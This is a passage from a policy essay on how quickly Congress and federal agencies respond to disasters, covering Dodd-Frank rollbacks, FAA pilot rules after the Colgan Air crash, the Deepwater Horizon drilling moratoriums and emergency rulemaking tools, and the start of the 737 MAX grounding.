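Congress narrowed one Dodd–Frank requirement before the largest banks had to comply with it. Section 716 required banks with insured deposits to move some of their trading in swaps, a type of derivative contract, to affiliates without federal support. Regulators had given large banks until July 2015 to comply. In December 2014, Congress amended the section in a government funding bill, which President Obama signed. The amendment limited the requirement to certain swaps based on asset-backed securities, so banks no longer had to move most of the trading it originally covered.

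The 2018 reversal was broader. Dodd–Frank had imposed stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. A law that Trump signed on May 24, 2018 raised that threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. The law also exempted most banks with less than $10 billion from the Volcker rule. Coffee estimated that the new threshold freed about two dozen banks. He wrote that almost everyone agreed the old threshold had been too low, but he doubted the new one because Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two.

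Midsized banks had lobbied hard for the change. Gould and Van Loo name Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank among its major backers, and attribute their 2023 failures partly to weak oversight and low capital. The old rules might not have saved them, since rising interest rates caused much of Silicon Valley Bank's losses and the Federal Reserve had assumed in its 2022 stress test that rates would stay low.

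### Whether crisis laws should expire

Romano and Coffee both think Congress regulates finance badly, but they disagree about when it does the most damage. Romano argues that legislators have to be seen to act before anyone understands a crisis's causes, so they adopt proposals that advocates had already prepared for other problems. Such laws are hard to correct. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and exempting even the smallest companies from one expensive audit requirement took eight years. Romano proposes that crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. A panel of independent experts would review each law before the deadline, and Congress would have to vote on the result.

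Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, replies that financial reform rarely passes except after a crisis. Like Gould and Van Loo, he thinks a crisis only briefly overcomes the industry's advantage over poorly organized investors. Once the industry regains that advantage, he argues, agencies weaken the law as they carry it out. He opposes automatic expiry dates for such laws because the industry would dominate the review, and he believes agencies and Congress usually correct real mistakes fairly soon.

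Romano answers that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers lobby in quiet times too, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She also finds Coffee inconsistent, arguing that agencies can't both sensibly repair bad laws and surrender to the industry. But they can do both if the industry complains about useful restrictions as well as costly mistakes.

Dodd–Frank gives Romano's argument some support. In 2009 Congress created a commission to investigate the causes of the crisis, then passed the Act without waiting for its report, which appeared in January 2011. The Act also left out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies that had received $187 billion in federal aid by the end of 2012. Coffee blames this omission on politics, arguing that most members of Congress wanted mortgages to remain easy to get. If he is right, Congress would have left the two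 companies out even with better information.

More time doesn't guarantee a better rule either. International regulators negotiated the Basel II rules on bank capital from 1998 to 2004, with more expertise than Congress and less public pressure. Romano herself argues that these rules still made the crisis worse by encouraging banks to hold mortgage securities.

Coffee's best evidence is section 956, under which years of delay and industry opposition left no rule in force. The Act as a whole fits his account less well. He wrote in 2018 that it had been "significantly crippled", but American Banker's *Dodd-Frank at 10* found it largely intact in 2020, including the Volcker rule and the stricter standards for the largest banks.

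*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Feinstein, 2021) questions whether major financial laws depend so heavily on crises. Gould and Van Loo respond that the paper's examples include laws that loosened regulation, such as the Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999. The 2018 law is similar, since Congress passed it in calm conditions and it mainly reduced requirements on banks.

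Romano's proposal would have worked poorly for Dodd–Frank. With a limit of five or six years, the Act would have expired in July 2015 or July 2016. The general compliance date for the Volcker rule was July 21, 2015, so the expert panel would have had at most a year of evidence about the rule's full effects. In July 2016, agencies had still not finished 116 of the 390 required rulemakings. A Republican Congress would also have had to approve renewal, and almost every Republican had voted against the Act in 2010. Banks would have had a further reason to delay the remaining rules, since any rule still unfinished when the Act expired might never have bound them.

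## Colgan Air 3407 and the rules for airline pilots

President Obama signed the Airline Safety Act on August 1, 2010, eleven days after Dodd–Frank. Like Dodd–Frank, it left most of the details to later rules, but a single agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had to write them. A stalemate between regulators, like the one that blocked the rule on bankers' pay, therefore can't explain how long the rules took. The FAA published a rule on pilots' rest 17 months after the signing and a rule on pilots' employment records almost 11 years after it.

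### The crash and the statute

On February 12, 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 slowed down too much as it approached Buffalo, New York. A device called a stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn the captain of an approaching stall, in which the wings lose lift. He pulled back on the column when he should have lowered the nose, and the plane stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

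The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't make rules, adopted its report on February 2, 2010. It identified the captain's response as the probable cause and also criticized how Colgan kept and analyzed its training records. According to the FAA's *Pilot Records Database* (2021), the captain had failed flight tests in 1991, 2002 and 2007, the last at Colgan. A 1996 law required airlines to request five years of records from a new pilot's previous employers, but not to request the FAA's records of failed tests, and Colgan had not done so.

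Congress passed the Act six months after the investigators reported, whereas it had passed Dodd–Frank without waiting for its own inquiry to finish. The Act became law 535 days after the crash. The Oil Pollution Act had taken about three weeks less.

Meanwhile, the FAA had tried a voluntary approach. Its usual tool for urgent safety problems, the airworthiness directive, can correct a fault in an aircraft but not in how airlines hire or train pilots. In June 2009 the agency announced a "Call to Action", under which airlines promised to request the fuller FAA records before hiring pilots. Few seem to have kept the promise. *FAA Delays in Establishing a Pilot Records Database Limit Air Carriers’ Access* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, counted more than 20,000 standard record requests from airlines between 2012 and 2014 but fewer than 8,000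 for the fuller records. Six of the nine airlines the auditors visited did not request the fuller records at all, and the FAA had not checked whether airlines were doing so.

### Six rules and their deadlines

The table shows six rules that followed from the Act. Both lags start on the day of the crash.

| Rule | Statutory deadline | Published | Last main compliance date | Rule lag | Compliance lag |
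|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot rest (passenger airlines only) | August 1, 2011 | January 4, 2012 | January 2014 | 2 years 11 months | 4 years 11 months |
| Flight-hour minimums | August 1, 2012 | July 2013 | August 2013 | 4 years 5 months | 4 years 6 months |
| Pilot training | October 1, 2011 | November 2013 | March 2019 | 4 years 9 months | 10 years 1 month |
| Safety management | August 1, 2012 | January 2015 | March 2018 | 5 years 11 months | 9 years 1 month |
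| Mentoring and leadership | August 1, 2013 | February 2020 | April 2023 | 11 years | 14 years 2 months |
| Pilot records database | None in the Act; April 30, 2017 in a later law | June 10, 2021 | September 9, 2024 | 12 years 4 months | 15 years 7 months |

The FAA missed every deadline, by five months for the rest rule and by more than six and a half years for the mentoring rule. The DOT Office of Inspector General's 2013 audit, *FAA and Industry Are Advancing the Airline Safety Act*, attributes the delays up to that point to the ordinary steps of rulemaking and to industry opposition. But both causes apply to all six rules, so they don't explain why some took much longer than others.

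### Rest, flight hours and training

The rest rule came first largely because the FAA had started work on it before Congress acted. The agency's June 2009 plan included a new rule on fatigue, and the FAA published a proposal before the Act's deadline of February 2011. The final rule replaced limits that the agency had last changed in 1985. The new limits depended on when a pilot's working day began, how many flights it included and how many time zones the pilot crossed.

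The FAA excluded cargo airlines from the new limits because it calculated that including them would cost more than the benefits were worth. Cargo airlines can adopt the limits voluntarily but have no deadline to do so, although tired cargo pilots fly in the same airspace as passenger planes.

Airlines fought harder over how many flight hours new pilots needed. The Act required every airline pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Previously, only captains needed one, and first officers (the second pilots) could start with 250 hours. Airlines argued that the quality and type of a pilot's experience mattered more than the number of hours. The FAA published its proposed rule in February 2012, 13 months late.

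The FAA could not delay indefinitely, however, because the certificate requirement would take effect in August 2013 with or without a rule. Under the FAA's proposal, former military pilots could qualify with 750 hours and graduates of four-year aviation programs with 1,000. These exceptions depended on a final rule, so even airlines that disliked the minimums had a reason to want it finished. The FAA published it a few weeks before the requirement took effect. The ban behind the Volcker rule had put similar pressure on bank regulators.

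The automatic date created a risk that many first officers would not be certified in time. At two regional airlines that the DOT Office of Inspector General visited, more than 75 percent of first officers lacked the certificate, and neither airline had a plan for getting them certified by the deadline. The FAA declined to count how many pilots nationwide lacked it.

Both pilots on the Colgan flight had well over 1,500 hours, so the minimum would not have disqualified either of them. The training rule was more relevant because it required airlines to teach pilots how to recognize and recover from a stall. The FAA had first proposed new training requirements in January 2009, a month before the crash. Airlines objected that the draft prescribed hours of training instead of the skills pilots most needed. The FAA issued a second proposal in May 2011, less than five months before the Act's deadline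 for the final rule. The agency then spent more than eight months reviewing comments before it moved the rule to the next stage, and it published the final rule in November 2013.

Airlines had until March 2019 to comply with the main training requirements. The period was long partly because many flight simulators could not realistically reproduce a full stall, so airlines and simulator makers had to upgrade them. Full training for the error that caused the Colgan crash therefore became compulsory ten years after the crash, although many airlines had changed their courses sooner.

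### Safety management and mentoring

A safety management system is an airline's formal process for looking for hazards in its daily operations and tracking whether it has dealt with them. The FAA met the Act's deadline for a proposed rule in November 2010, and 80 of 84 airlines had joined a voluntary trial by the 2013 audit.

Small airlines were the main difficulty. They feared that the FAA would require systems designed for much larger companies, and they had less experience with similar programs. All 24 airlines with more than 50 aircraft let employees report safety problems without fear of punishment, but only 17 of the 41 with 15 or fewer did. Many small airlines also could not afford the equipment to collect and analyze flight data. Airlines and the NTSB also worried that lawyers might obtain the safety data for use in lawsuits, which could discourage employees from reporting problems,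 and the proposal did not address this concern.

The mentoring rule took five years longer. The Act told the FAA to require airlines to set up pilot mentoring, leadership training and professional development committees. The benefits of these programs were hard to estimate, as were those of the control-room reviews after Three Mile Island. Regional airlines said a mentoring program might not be worth its cost because their pilots left so often for larger companies. By January 2013 the FAA's proposal was more than 17 months overdue, and the auditors reported that the agency was still trying to balance costs and benefits.

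The wait also discouraged airlines from acting voluntarily. Seven of the nine airlines in the 2013 audit had no formal mentoring program, and none had a professional development program for pilots. They told the auditors that building a program before the final rule was risky because the FAA might then require a different one. A pending rule can therefore leave the public less protected for a time than if airlines had expected no rule and built their own programs.

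### The pilot records database

The database was meant to solve the problem that Colgan's hiring had exposed. It would let airlines look up a pilot's failed tests, training records and dismissals in one place, instead of writing to each employer the pilot chose to list. The lag could reasonably be measured from before the crash. In January 2005, after a fatal accident off the Bahamas, the NTSB recommended requiring airlines to obtain records of failed flight tests before hiring a pilot. The FAA replied that this would need a new rule, and revised its guidance instead.

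Congress set no deadline for the database rule in 2010. FAA officials told the DOT Office of Inspector General that progress had been slow partly because they had assigned staff to the parts of the Act that did have deadlines. In the year before the August 2015 audit, the FAA postponed its proposal four times.

The database also raised harder technical questions than the other rules. The FAA interpreted the Act as covering records back to 2005, some of which airlines kept only on paper. Airlines' records also differed. Traditional training programs put an instructor's comments in the pilot's own file, while some newer programs analyzed comments without names to find weaknesses in the course. The Act also required the FAA to include state driving records, but its search tool matched pilots by name and physical description. In a one-week test, the agency searched for 3,000 pilots and got about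 900 possible matches, fewer than 20 of which were correct.

Privacy was also in dispute. Pilots objected that an examiner's comments could be subjective or irrelevant and would follow them for life. Airlines did not want to share the comments either. Some FAA officials feared that if the database included comments, airlines would tell examiners to stop writing them, leaving even the pilot's current employer with less information.

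Still, the FAA could have done some of the work without a rule, by combining the test results and accident records it kept in two separate offices. In 2015 it was still waiting for the rulemaking to do so. Meanwhile, companies' records were disappearing, because more than 750 companies merged or closed in the four years after the Act and the FAA had no procedure for saving their files. The auditors estimated that another 550 would merge or close before the final rule, which the agency then expected in 2017.

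In July 2016 Congress gave the FAA until April 30, 2017 to establish the database. The FAA missed the deadline and did not publish a proposal until March 30, 2020. It received about 800 comments, dropped a planned user fee and asked for less subjective detail in the records. Corporate flight departments and some other operators could keep many records themselves until a hiring airline requested them. An airline can see a pilot's file only with the pilot's consent. The FAA (2021) announced the final rule on May 26 and credited the Colgan victims' families with making the database a reality.

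Under the rule, airlines had to start reporting new records and checking the database in June 2022, and to add records from 2015 onward by June 2023. Older records were due by September 9, 2024. The old system of requests under the 1996 law ended the same day, according to AIN's *The Double-edged Sword of the Pilot Records Database* (2024). The final rule came about three and a half years later than the FAA had forecast in 2015, but the agency shortened the phase-in, so full compliance slipped only about a year from the forecast date of 2023.

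The FAA estimated the net cost at $67 million over ten years. It also expected the database to save airlines money each year once the old system ended, because electronic searches are cheaper than forms sent by mail and fax. The delay therefore postponed these expected savings as well as a safety measure.

### Atlas Air flight 3591

On February 23, 2019, ten years after the Colgan crash, an Atlas Air Boeing 767 was flying Amazon cargo to Houston. The first officer was at the controls when his wrist or watch, probably by accident, hit a switch that made the plane speed up and raise its nose. He seems to have mistaken the acceleration for a steep climb and pushed the plane into a dive. It crashed 32 seconds after he hit the switch, killing all three people on board.

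NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020) lists the first officer's training difficulties at four earlier airlines. He had left CommutAir in 2011 and Air Wisconsin in 2012 without completing initial training, and he mentioned neither job when he applied to Atlas. Under the 1996 law, Atlas could request records only from the employers it knew about. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to create the database "in a sufficiently robust and timely manner" among the factors that contributed to the crash. The five board members voted unanimously to add the FAA's inaction to the findings, according to Transport Topics' *FAA's Failure to Cull Bad Pilots Cited in Fatal Atlas Crash*.

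An official investigation connected the delay to three deaths, which is unusually direct evidence of the harm a late rule can do. Some board members went further and said a finished database could have prevented the Atlas Air crash, according to Claims Journal's *Safety Board Cites Cockpit Crew Failures in Atlas Air Fatal Crash* (2020). The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, accused the FAA of "dragging their feet through quicksand".

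That stronger claim is doubtful, because Atlas did not make good use of the records it had. The first officer's previous employer, Mesa Airlines, had sent a file showing that he had recently tried and failed to become a captain. The file described him as "returning to FO" (first officer), and neither Atlas's personnel staff nor its outside contractor understood that this meant he had failed. He had begun simulator training before the records arrived. The NTSB acknowledged that nobody knows how Atlas would have treated the missing information, but it would have shown a pattern across several employers, which is harder to overlook than one ambiguous phrase.

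Atlas hired the first officer in the summer of 2017, a few months after the deadline Congress had set, but the database might not have included the first officer's earlier records even if the FAA had met that deadline. The phase-in schedule the FAA eventually adopted gave airlines more than three years to enter records from before 2015. If the FAA had published the same rule in April 2017, CommutAir and Air Wisconsin could have waited until mid-2020 to enter theirs. To ensure that the records were in the database when Atlas was hiring, the FAA would have needed to publish the rule by about the spring of 2014. That was possible in principle, since it had published the training rule a few months before then.

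### The 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet arriving from Wichita, Kansas, collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The FAA first responded quickly because it controls the airspace. Two days after the collision, it barred most helicopters from routes near the airport, and in March 2025 it made the restrictions permanent. Controllers are also no longer allowed to rely solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, according to Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

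New equipment has taken longer. Aircraft in busy airspace must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position every second, but not ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and warns pilots about nearby traffic. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that such a system could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The NTSB has recommended requiring it since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), so the lag counted from that recommendation would already be about 18 years.

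The two chambers of Congress passed rival bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act required ADS-B In and sharply limited an exemption that let military aircraft fly without broadcasting. The House's ALERT Act left the equipment standards to the FAA and gave the military more exceptions. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for the Senate bill, but it failed by one vote because the fast-track procedure required a two-thirds majority. Nearly all Democrats supported it, while Republicans voted 132 to 77 against it, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

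An Army investigation, made public in October 2026, strengthened the Senate's position by recommending that Army helicopters use ADS-B Out around Washington and carry receivers over large cities. The Black Hawk's crew had permission to fly without broadcasting, but its equipment had also partly failed, so ending the exemption alone might not have been enough. The Army has since begun inspecting the settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters.

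On November 17, 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement on the requirements for civilian aircraft, but the military provisions were still unsettled. The four committees reached a final agreement on December 7, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The bill would require ADS-B In and stop the military from using the exemption for routine or training flights. The FAA would have one year to change its regulations to match the narrower exemption.

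Congress had not passed the bill by December 7, 677 days after the collision. That is already three days longer than the time from Lehman's bankruptcy to the signing of Dodd–Frank. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

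## Deepwater Horizon and the use of emergency powers

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers and sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil flowed into the Gulf until July 15. The Interior Department already had the power to act quickly, as the FAA did after the collision near Reagan National. Interior stopped most deepwater drilling 38 days after the blowout and had a binding safety rule in force after 177 days, but its main rule on preventing blowouts took six years. Congress never passed a comparable safety law, so this case has no enactment lag.

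### The two moratoriums

The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act lets the Interior Department suspend drilling that threatens serious, irreparable or immediate harm. On May 28, 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar used this power to halt drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including on 33 rigs that already had permits. Companies that supplied boats and shipyard services to the rigs sued on June 7. On June 22, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010).

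Feldman did not dispute that Interior could suspend drilling, but he found that it had probably acted arbitrarily because it had not explained why one failed rig made all the others an immediate danger. Salazar's memorandum was a single page. The safety report behind it discussed the risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the moratorium applied from 500 feet. Interior also seemed not to have considered a narrower measure, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety requirements. The report's summary gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. Interior had in fact added the blanket halt after the experts it consulted had reviewed the report, and eight of them said publicly that they opposed it.

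An appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium on July 8. Four days later Salazar withdrew it and issued a new one, this time with a 22-page explanation. The Interior Department's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* cited new evidence that the industry could not contain a deepwater blowout and that the BP spill was straining response capacity. The new order defined the banned drilling by equipment instead of depth. Feldman later wrote in *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2010) that it covered exactly the same rigs as the first moratorium and ended on the same date, November 30.

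The judge also held Interior in contempt for reviving the ban. The appeals court reversed that finding two to one in November 2012, calling its decision narrow. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) quotes the court's reasoning that Interior had not clearly violated the injunction "as drafted". An agency that loses in court because it explained an emergency order badly can therefore often issue a similar order with a better explanation.

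The second moratorium ended before Feldman could decide whether the better explanation was good enough. Salazar lifted it on October 12, about seven weeks early and on the day the last briefs were due, according to JURIST's *US government lifts deepwater drilling moratorium* (2010). The midterm elections were less than a month away, and an Associated Press report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Obama Administration Lifts Deepwater Drilling Ban* (2010) listed the moratorium among the policies hurting Democrats. Salazar said in the Interior Department's *Salazar* (2010) that new rules and better containment equipment had reduced the risk. Each company would have to show that it could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout, and its chief executive would have to certify that it complied with the rules.

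Deepwater drilling still did not resume. Before the spill, Interior had usually decided on a drilling permit within two weeks. By February 2011, five applications had been waiting for at least four months, not counting the time under the moratoriums. The government blamed strained resources and the new requirements. In *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011), Feldman gave Interior 30 days to approve or reject the five applications. On February 28, Interior approved its first deepwater well since the spill. The halt had lasted nine months in practice, with no formal ban for about half of that time.

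### The drilling safety rules

On June 8, while the first moratorium was in force, Interior also issued a notice, the Minerals Management Service's *Increased Safety Measures for Energy Development on the OCS* (2010), that required all offshore operators to take ten new safety measures. Interior argued that the notice merely interpreted existing rules, but Feldman ruled on October 19 that it imposed new duties and was void because Interior had not asked for public comment.

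The ruling had little practical effect, because five days earlier Interior had put most of the notice's lasting requirements into an interim final rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (BOEMRE, 2010). BOEMRE was the former Minerals Management Service, which Interior had renamed after the spill. The rule left out one-time duties, such as recertifying the blowout preventers used in new floating operations, so those lost their legal force.

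A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of a well. In an emergency, its shear rams are supposed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. The interim rule required an independent engineer to verify that the rams could cut the pipe in use. It also required more pressure tests, and a professional engineer had to certify that each well had two tested barriers against escaping oil and gas.

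BOEMRE had to find good cause to skip the usual proposal. It argued that waiting for comments would increase the risk of another blowout, since most rigs in federal waters used similar blowout preventers from a few manufacturers. GAO noted that the same finding removed the 60-day wait that normally applies to a major rule.

BOEMRE estimated that the rule would cost $183 million a year. It assumed that, without the rule, a catastrophic spill would happen once every 26 years and cost $16.3 billion, an average cost of about $631 million a year. The rule would therefore pay for itself if it made such a spill about 29 percent less likely. BOEMRE knew of no studies that measured the actual reduction in risk, but it thought a reduction of that size was reasonable to expect.

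Like the NRC's orders of January 1980, the rule was quick partly because it required little new equipment. BOEMRE believed that about 80 percent of seabed blowout preventers already allowed an underwater robot to operate all the required functions. It expected operators to complete many of the other steps within a week.

A second rule appeared the next day, October 15, requiring offshore companies to have safety management programs. The Interior Department's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2018) lists it among rules issued since 2010, but Interior had proposed it in 2009, before the blowout.

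The interim rule remained in force for two years, until the final version, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012), took effect. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which had by then taken over safety regulation from BOEMRE, issued the final rule.

Harder changes took longer. When Salazar lifted the moratorium in October 2010, he expected regulators to consider backup shear rams and better sensors in later rules. BSEE published its well control rule in April 2016. The rule required two sets of shear rams on seabed blowout preventers, but operators had until April 2021 to comply.

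| Step | Date | Time from the blowout (April 20, 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| First moratorium | May 28, 2010 | 38 days |
| Safety notice | June 8, 2010 | 49 days |
| Court blocks the first moratorium | June 22, 2010 | 63 days |
| Second moratorium | July 12, 2010 | 83 days |
| Second moratorium lifted | October 12, 2010 | 175 days |
| Interim final drilling safety rule | October 14, 2010 | 177 days |
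| Final version of the interim rule | August 22, 2012 | 2 years 4 months |
| Well control rule | April 29, 2016 | 6 years |
| Well control rule loosened | May 15, 2019 | 9 years 1 month |
| Second set of shear rams due | April 29, 2021 | 11 years |
| Well control rule tightened | August 23, 2023 | 13 years 4 months |
| Proposal to loosen it again | February 23, 2026 | 15 years 10 months |

The first Trump administration ordered a review of the well control rule in April 2017 and took two years to change it. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) justified the revision by the money it would save industry and said it maintained safety. BSEE had already been excusing operators from parts of the 2016 rule. *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a timeline by Harvard's environmental law program, cites reports of 1,700 waivers before the revision.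 Under President Biden, BSEE said the 2019 version had weakened some safety provisions, and it reversed several of the changes.

The latest proposal is much smaller. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed preventer, and would no longer have to send BSEE the qualifications of their independent inspectors unless it asked. BSEE estimates that the changes would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years. BSEE does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

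### Why Congress passed no safety law

The Interior Department could write drilling rules under its existing statute, so Congress had less reason to hurry. The House still passed a bill on July 30, 2010, by 209 votes to 193. It covered new safety standards, royalties, conservation funding and liability. The bill removed the $75 million limit that the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 had set on an offshore operator's liability for damages beyond cleanup costs.

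The provision for unlimited liability caused much of the trouble in the Senate. Republicans and some Democrats from oil-producing states argued that it would drive smaller companies out of the Gulf because they could not get insurance. On August 3, the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on holding a vote.

By then some of the urgency had gone. BP had agreed in June 2010 to put $20 billion into a compensation fund and had capped the well in July. After the Exxon Valdez spill, by contrast, new spills kept the subject in the news until Congress acted. Republicans won the House in November, and the president's commission on the disaster did not report until January 2011.

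The moratorium may also have drawn Gulf politicians' attention away from drilling safety, because ending it was more pressing to them. Senator Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, held up the president's nominee for budget director that fall to protest the halt in drilling. In 2012 Congress passed a law that sent most of the water pollution fines from the spill to the Gulf region, but the law did not set safety standards for drilling.

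### Legal tools for acting quickly

Interior used two of the main emergency tools available to American agencies. OSHA has a third, the emergency temporary standard.

| Tool | What triggers it | How fast it works | How long it lasts | How courts review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately effective order | A danger defined in the agency's own statute | Days | Until the agency lifts it or its term ends | Whether the agency had the power and explained its choice |
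| Interim final rule | Usually good cause to skip prior comment | Weeks or months to write, then often immediate | Usually no limit | Whether the reasons for skipping comment were strong enough |
| OSHA emergency temporary standard | A "grave danger" to workers that makes the standard necessary | Weeks or months to write, then immediate | OSHA must replace it within six months | Whether the evidence shows both danger and need |

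An agency can issue an emergency order only if a statute authorizes it. The FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and the Commerce Department's use of export controls against two AI models in 2026 both relied on powers that Congress had granted earlier for more general purposes. An agency without such a power can only ask companies to act, as OSHA found after the Phillips explosion.

Agencies also use interim final rules when there has been no disaster. For example, the Interior Department's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (December 2026) set procedures for directing energy supplies under a defense law and allowed 60 days for comments afterward.

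Courts interpret good cause narrowly, but they are more receptive to arguments about safety than to arguments about a company's convenience. After the September 11 attacks, the government adopted rules without prior comment for revoking the certificates of pilots it considered security threats, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld them in 2004. In 2012 the same court struck down an interim EPA rule that let truck makers pay a penalty to sell engines exceeding a pollution limit. The rule mainly helped one manufacturer, and the court did not consider that company's difficulties an emergency.

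The agency must state its finding of good cause in the rule itself. Interior's June 2010 notice lacked the protection of such a finding because the government defended it only as an interpretation. The same measures would have had a better chance in court if issued in June as an interim final rule, but Interior would have needed more time to write the justification.

OSHA's emergency standards have a worse record. The agency issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and six faced court challenges. Judges blocked four completely and one in part. The last of the nine lowered the limit for asbestos in November 1983. OSHA estimated that it would save at least 80 lives, but an appeals court found the estimate too uncertain and doubted the need for emergency action when OSHA could enforce its existing rules on respirators.

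OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until the COVID-19 pandemic. In November 2021 it required employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated or regularly tested. The Supreme Court blocked the standard 6–3 in January 2022. The majority held that OSHA probably had power over workplace dangers but not over general risks to public health. So a clear emergency was not enough to justify a measure that the majority thought Congress had not authorized.

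### Whether stopgaps speed up lasting rules

Stopgap measures are easier to lift than regulations or statutes. Salazar ended the moratorium with a signed decision, whereas loosening the well control rule required a proposal, public comments and stated reasons. Changing the double-hull schedule would have required an act of Congress.

In May 2010, after the blowout, Salazar ordered the separation of offshore leasing from safety enforcement, so that officials who promoted drilling would not also police it. Congress never required that separation by statute, so it too was vulnerable to reversal. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus again (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Former investigators of the old regulator had warned that a merger could weaken oversight.

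An emergency moratorium is easy to lift, which can be an advantage if it was too broad. Feldman criticized the first moratorium partly because it punished rigs with good safety records. A statute written in those weeks might have made the same mistake and taken years to correct, as Romano argues about financial laws.

A stopgap can speed up a lasting rule if companies dislike the stopgap more than the rule. The drilling moratorium probably had this effect. BOEMRE justified the interim rule partly by saying it needed the new requirements before it could allow drilling again, so oil companies had a reason to want the rule finished. Once Interior lifted the moratorium, the companies no longer had that reason to support further rules. The 2016 rule took another five and a half years, though some of that time went to investigations and technical work that Interior could not have skipped.

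An expiry date can also put pressure on the agency. In the 1970s OSHA issued permanent standards for asbestos, vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP about six months after its emergency standards, far faster than its average of more than seven years. However, OSHA also finished a permanent benzene standard within nine months of an emergency standard that a court had blocked. The agency may have moved fast because it considered these dangers urgent, and it faced fewer procedural requirements then.

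There is also evidence that stopgap rules can take the place of a final decision. In December 2012 GAO reported on a sample of major rules that agencies had issued without a prior proposal. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of these rules but had not responded to the comments on 26, either with a follow-up rule or in any other way. Some of the 26 may have needed no changes, but an agency has little reason to revisit an interim rule that has no expiry date.

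Even when an emergency rule has an expiry date, a permanent rule may not follow. In June 2021 OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect healthcare workers from COVID-19. It withdrew most of the standard that December because it could not finish a permanent one in time, and it abandoned work on the permanent standard in January 2025.

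## The Boeing 737 MAX: grounding, redesign and certification law

In 2018 the FAA issued a binding safety measure nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, much faster than the Interior Department issued its interim drilling rule after Deepwater Horizon. But the FAA's measure did not fix the cause of the crash, and four months later a second MAX crashed in much the same way.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software Boeing had added so that the MAX would handle like older 737s. The sensor measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the reading was too high,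 MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, to push the nose down. On the Lion Air flight it did this more than 20 times in about six minutes.

The table separates the correction of the plane, the change in the law and the rules and policies that followed from the law.

| Clock | Step | Date | Time from Lion Air (October 29, 2018) | Time from Ethiopian (March 10, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
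| Product | Emergency directive | November 7, 2018 | 9 days | Before the crash |
| Product | US grounding | March 13, 2019 | 135 days | 3 days |
| Product | FAA clears the MAX to fly | November 18, 2020 | 2 years 1 month | 1 year 8 months |
| Statute | Certification act signed | December 27, 2020 | 2 years 2 months | 1 year 10 months |
| Statute | Congress alters the crew-alerting requirement | December 29, 2022 | 4 years 2 months | 3 years 10 months |
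| Rule | Policy on appeals takes effect | January 1, 2023 | 4 years 2 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Rule | Safety management rule for manufacturers | April 26, 2024 | 5 years 6 months | 5 years 2 months |

The FAA cleared the redesigned 737 MAX under existing law, 39 days before President Trump signed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act.

### The first airworthiness directive

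Before issuing an airworthiness directive, the FAA must find that an unsafe condition is likely to exist or develop in other planes of the same design. The directive specifies which planes it covers, what their operators must do and by when. It is legally a rule, so the FAA normally has to propose it and take public comments. In an emergency, the agency can send the directive straight to owners before publishing it, and they must comply at once.

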